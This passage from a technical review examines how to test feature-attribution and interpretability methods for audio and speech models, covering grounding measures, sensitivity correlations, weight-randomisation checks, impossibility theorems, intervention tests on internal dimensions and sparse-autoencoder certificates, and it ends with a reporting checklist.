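Let $e_t$ be the amount of attribution in window $t$, $T$ the number of windows, and $G$ the set of windows containing the sounds the question is about. Attribution mass $A$ is the share of the total that falls on those sounds, and attribution density $D$ corrects for how long they last:

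$$A=\frac{\sum_{t\in G}e_t}{\sum_{t}e_t},\qquad D=\frac{A}{|G|/T}$$

If a dog barks in 4 of the 20 windows and those 4 windows receive 30 percent of the attribution, the mass is 0.3 and the density is 0.3 / (4/20) = 1.5. Morais and colleagues call an answer grounded if the density is above 1.

The average mass was similar in all five models, between 0.259 and 0.306, although their accuracy ranged from 55.0 to 78.4 percent. Between 66.6 and 72.5 percent of the wrong answers were grounded. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually locate the relevant sound and then misinterpret it.

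The measure may be too crude to support such a specific conclusion. If the attributions were pure noise, the density would still exceed 1 in very roughly half of cases. Wrong answers were also grounded about as often as answers in general. For Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate model, 72.5 percent of wrong answers were grounded, compared with 72.4 percent of all answers. The models may detect the right sound equally well in both cases, or the density may be unable to show the difference.

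Loudness is another possible explanation. Silencing a bark changes the recording more than silencing steady background noise, whatever the question is about. The fairest comparison is with silencing the other sounds in the scene, which also stand out from the background but are irrelevant to the question.

Each Shapley value is a rough estimate from about five random orders of the 20 windows, so Morais and colleagues limit their claims to averages over thousands of questions. The average mass was higher than the sounds' duration would predict for every model and type of question.

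Their edited scenes provide more direct evidence that doesn't depend on any attribution method. When they removed, repeated or reordered sounds so that the correct answer changed, Qwen3-Omni changed its answer in 45.9 percent of cases, and the least responsive model did so in 22.8 percent. So the models often fail to respond to relevant changes in the sound.

### Scores against measured sensitivity

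Researchers can check an attribution without labels by measuring how sensitive the model is to each part of the sound and correlating this with the attribution. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* for a model that detects faults in machines from their noise, but none of their recordings were speech.

One study divided each spectrogram into five 1,600-hertz bands, set one band at a time to zero, and measured how much the model's anomaly score changed. It then compared these changes with the average attribution in each band, using Spearman's rank correlation.

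| Method | Average correlation with measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.400 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because both mask regions of the spectrogram and measure the change in the output. Researchers could reduce this advantage by testing the scores with a different intervention from the one that produced them, such as adding noise to a band instead of setting it to zero.

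The paper describes retraining the model without each band in one place, but only masking the band in the test recording in another. If the researchers retrained the model, the changes in output don't measure the sensitivity of the model they explained. Some of the published p-values also don't fit their correlations. For one machine, a correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while for another, a correlation of 0.090 has a p-value that rounds to zero. The ranking of the methods is therefore more credible than the exact figures.

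A test on speech would need narrower bands, because the band from 0 to 1,600 hertz contains the pitch of the voice, the first formant and, for many vowels, the second formant.

### When methods agree

Methods that mark the same part of a recording may not be independent evidence, because many of them share a baseline or a way of removing sound and can make the same mistake. For example, if a classifier relies on a long pause, integrated gradients with a silent baseline and ablation by silencing both wrongly give the pause a score of zero.

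Methods can also agree because they all respond to an obvious property of the sound. In Buck and colleagues' maps, all four methods emphasised the low and middle frequencies, which usually had the most energy, but the maps' correlations with the measured sensitivity differed widely.

*Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) used a related measure, the share of frames that stay the same across explanations of three different recognisers. This share might be high only because every explanation marks the speech and not the silence, or low because the recognisers work differently.

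Disagreement between attribution methods is more informative than agreement, at least for one fixed model and output. It means that the methods measure different things or that at least one is inaccurate, and either possibility needs an explanation.

### Randomised weights

Researchers can detect attribution methods that describe the recording rather than the model by replacing the trained weights with random ones and recomputing the attribution map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Researchers can also train a model on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original model.

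*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Adebayo and colleagues used such checks to show that saliency maps can be insensitive to a model's parameters or labels. A map that only copied a recording's loudness would fail these checks, even if it looked convincing for every angry voice.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A method that generated random scores from the model's weights would pass, because it would produce a different map for each model, but none of the maps would be right. Some similarity between the maps for trained and untrained networks can also be legitimate, because both networks may respond more strongly to loud sounds than to quiet ones.

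### A limit on complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions, certain attributions are no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

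The theorem concerns what happens near the current input, for example whether raising the pitch slightly would make "angry" more likely. It has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way of interest near the input and follow a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally satisfy this.

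Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising one kind when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when the other is present, each taken for the worst possible model. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution does not improve on a coin.

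For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One such model is $f(x)=x$. Another rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at $x=1$. A complete method gives the feature a score of $f(1)-f(0)=1$ in both models, but raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

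These scores are still meaningful under the theorem because they account for the difference from the baseline. The theorem also does not cover the effect of moving a feature all the way to the baseline, such as silencing a word when the baseline is silence. The methods give the right answer for linear models, and the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change.

The result is also about worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were almost always close to guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The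 image features were single pixels, and the experiments included no audio, so the results may not carry over to words or to directions inside a speech model.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model repeatedly. Assume the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the aim is to detect whether a 5 percent change in the feature can move the output by more than 1 percent. For ten features that may change together, this takes about 20,000 runs to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. By the same formula, one feature needs only five runs:

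$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times0.01}{0.05}\right)^5\approx0.92$$

Interpretable dimensions are promising because once researchers have chosen one direction for pitch, they can measure its effect on a classifier directly and with little computation.

### Testing an internal dimension

The most informative test of a dimension's score is to predict how changing the dimension will affect the output, then make the change. The prediction depends on the kind of score. If a dimension has a value of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 in a linear head, setting it to zero should lower the logit by 1.2, and raising it by 0.5 should raise the logit by 0.3. If the dimension comes from an earlier layer, later layers may weaken or reverse these effects, and the test will show whether they do.

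Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure called infidelity that suits this purpose. It averages the squared difference between the predicted and observed changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_{\text{predicted}}-\Delta_{\text{observed}}\big)^2\Big]$$

If the predictions for two shifts are 0.3 and −0.3, and the observed changes are 0.2 and −0.5, infidelity is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. Researchers should test shifts of several sizes in both directions, on recordings they didn't use to find the dimension. They must also measure the output of the model they want to explain, not only the sound a vocoder resynthesises.

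Any large enough change to a vector can disrupt a network, so the experiment needs a control. The usual one is a shift of the same length in a random direction, but almost any direction associated with the output would have a larger effect than this. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the weight vector of a linear head, so a random shift would move the logit about 4 percent as far as an equal shift along the weight vector.

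A better control is another direction along which real recordings vary by a similar amount, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature with a similar typical activation. If shifting the representation along the "pitch" direction changes the emotion score no more than shifting it along a control does, there is little reason to single out pitch.

With an SAE, researchers also need to check that the reconstruction preserves what the model does. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal certificate for text models. They replace a layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers unchanged, and derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss from three measurements:

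- the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions, using only features that were active in a separate calibration set
- the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the one with reconstructions
- the share of new inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration set.

The final bound also includes a margin for the limited number of test inputs. The certificate counts as informative if the bound is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens.

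The results depended heavily on the layer in Llama-3-8B, a text model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the most likely next token stayed the same with reconstructions, and the model's loss with them. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits.

| Layer | Same most likely token (%) | Loss with reconstructions (bits) | Informative certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 15.7 | No |
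| 12 | 14.7 | 12.1 | No |
| 20 | 36.2 | 8.7 | Yes |
| 30 | 67.0 | 6.2 | Yes |

With the layer 4 reconstructions, the model could do almost nothing, so features found there could hardly explain its predictions on their own. Some of the damage may come from the test, which kept only a fixed number of the largest features even if the SAE had been trained under a different rule. Results varied much less between layers in GPT-2 Small, so later layers aren't always safer.

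The certificate's standard is low. Layer 20 meets it even though the most likely token changed in nearly two thirds of cases. As Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal emphasise, the certificate also does not show whether the features have clear meanings or cause particular outputs.

For a speech classifier, it would be simpler to report how many recordings keep their label after reconstruction and how far the logits move. Overall accuracy or F1 isn't enough, because it can stay the same while reconstruction corrects some decisions and makes others wrong.

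### What to state when reporting an attribution

A reader can judge an attribution only if the researchers state the following:

- The output they explained, such as a logit, a probability or the difference between two classes, and whether it belongs to the predicted or the correct answer.
- The model and layer, and how the recordings were chosen, including whether the model's mistakes were among them.
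- The unit they scored, and whether they perturbed that unit directly or added up finer scores afterwards.
- The baseline or filler, and how the results change with another one.
- The number of random perturbations, and how well the scores agree between repeated runs and between retrained models.
- For a deletion or insertion test, the order of removal, the quantity plotted, the whole curve, and a random control with the same amount and shape of damage.
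- For a known-answer test, where the labels came from, whether the model needs the labelled sound, and how well a map of loudness or word timing would score.
- For an internal dimension, how they found and named it, which recordings they used, and how well its value tracks the named property on other recordings.
- The predicted and observed effects of changing that dimension, next to the effects of comparable changes in other directions.
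- For an SAE, how often the output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and how much of the explained output remains in the reconstruction error.
- The claim they are making: where the evidence was, which property the model used, or what would happen if that property changed.
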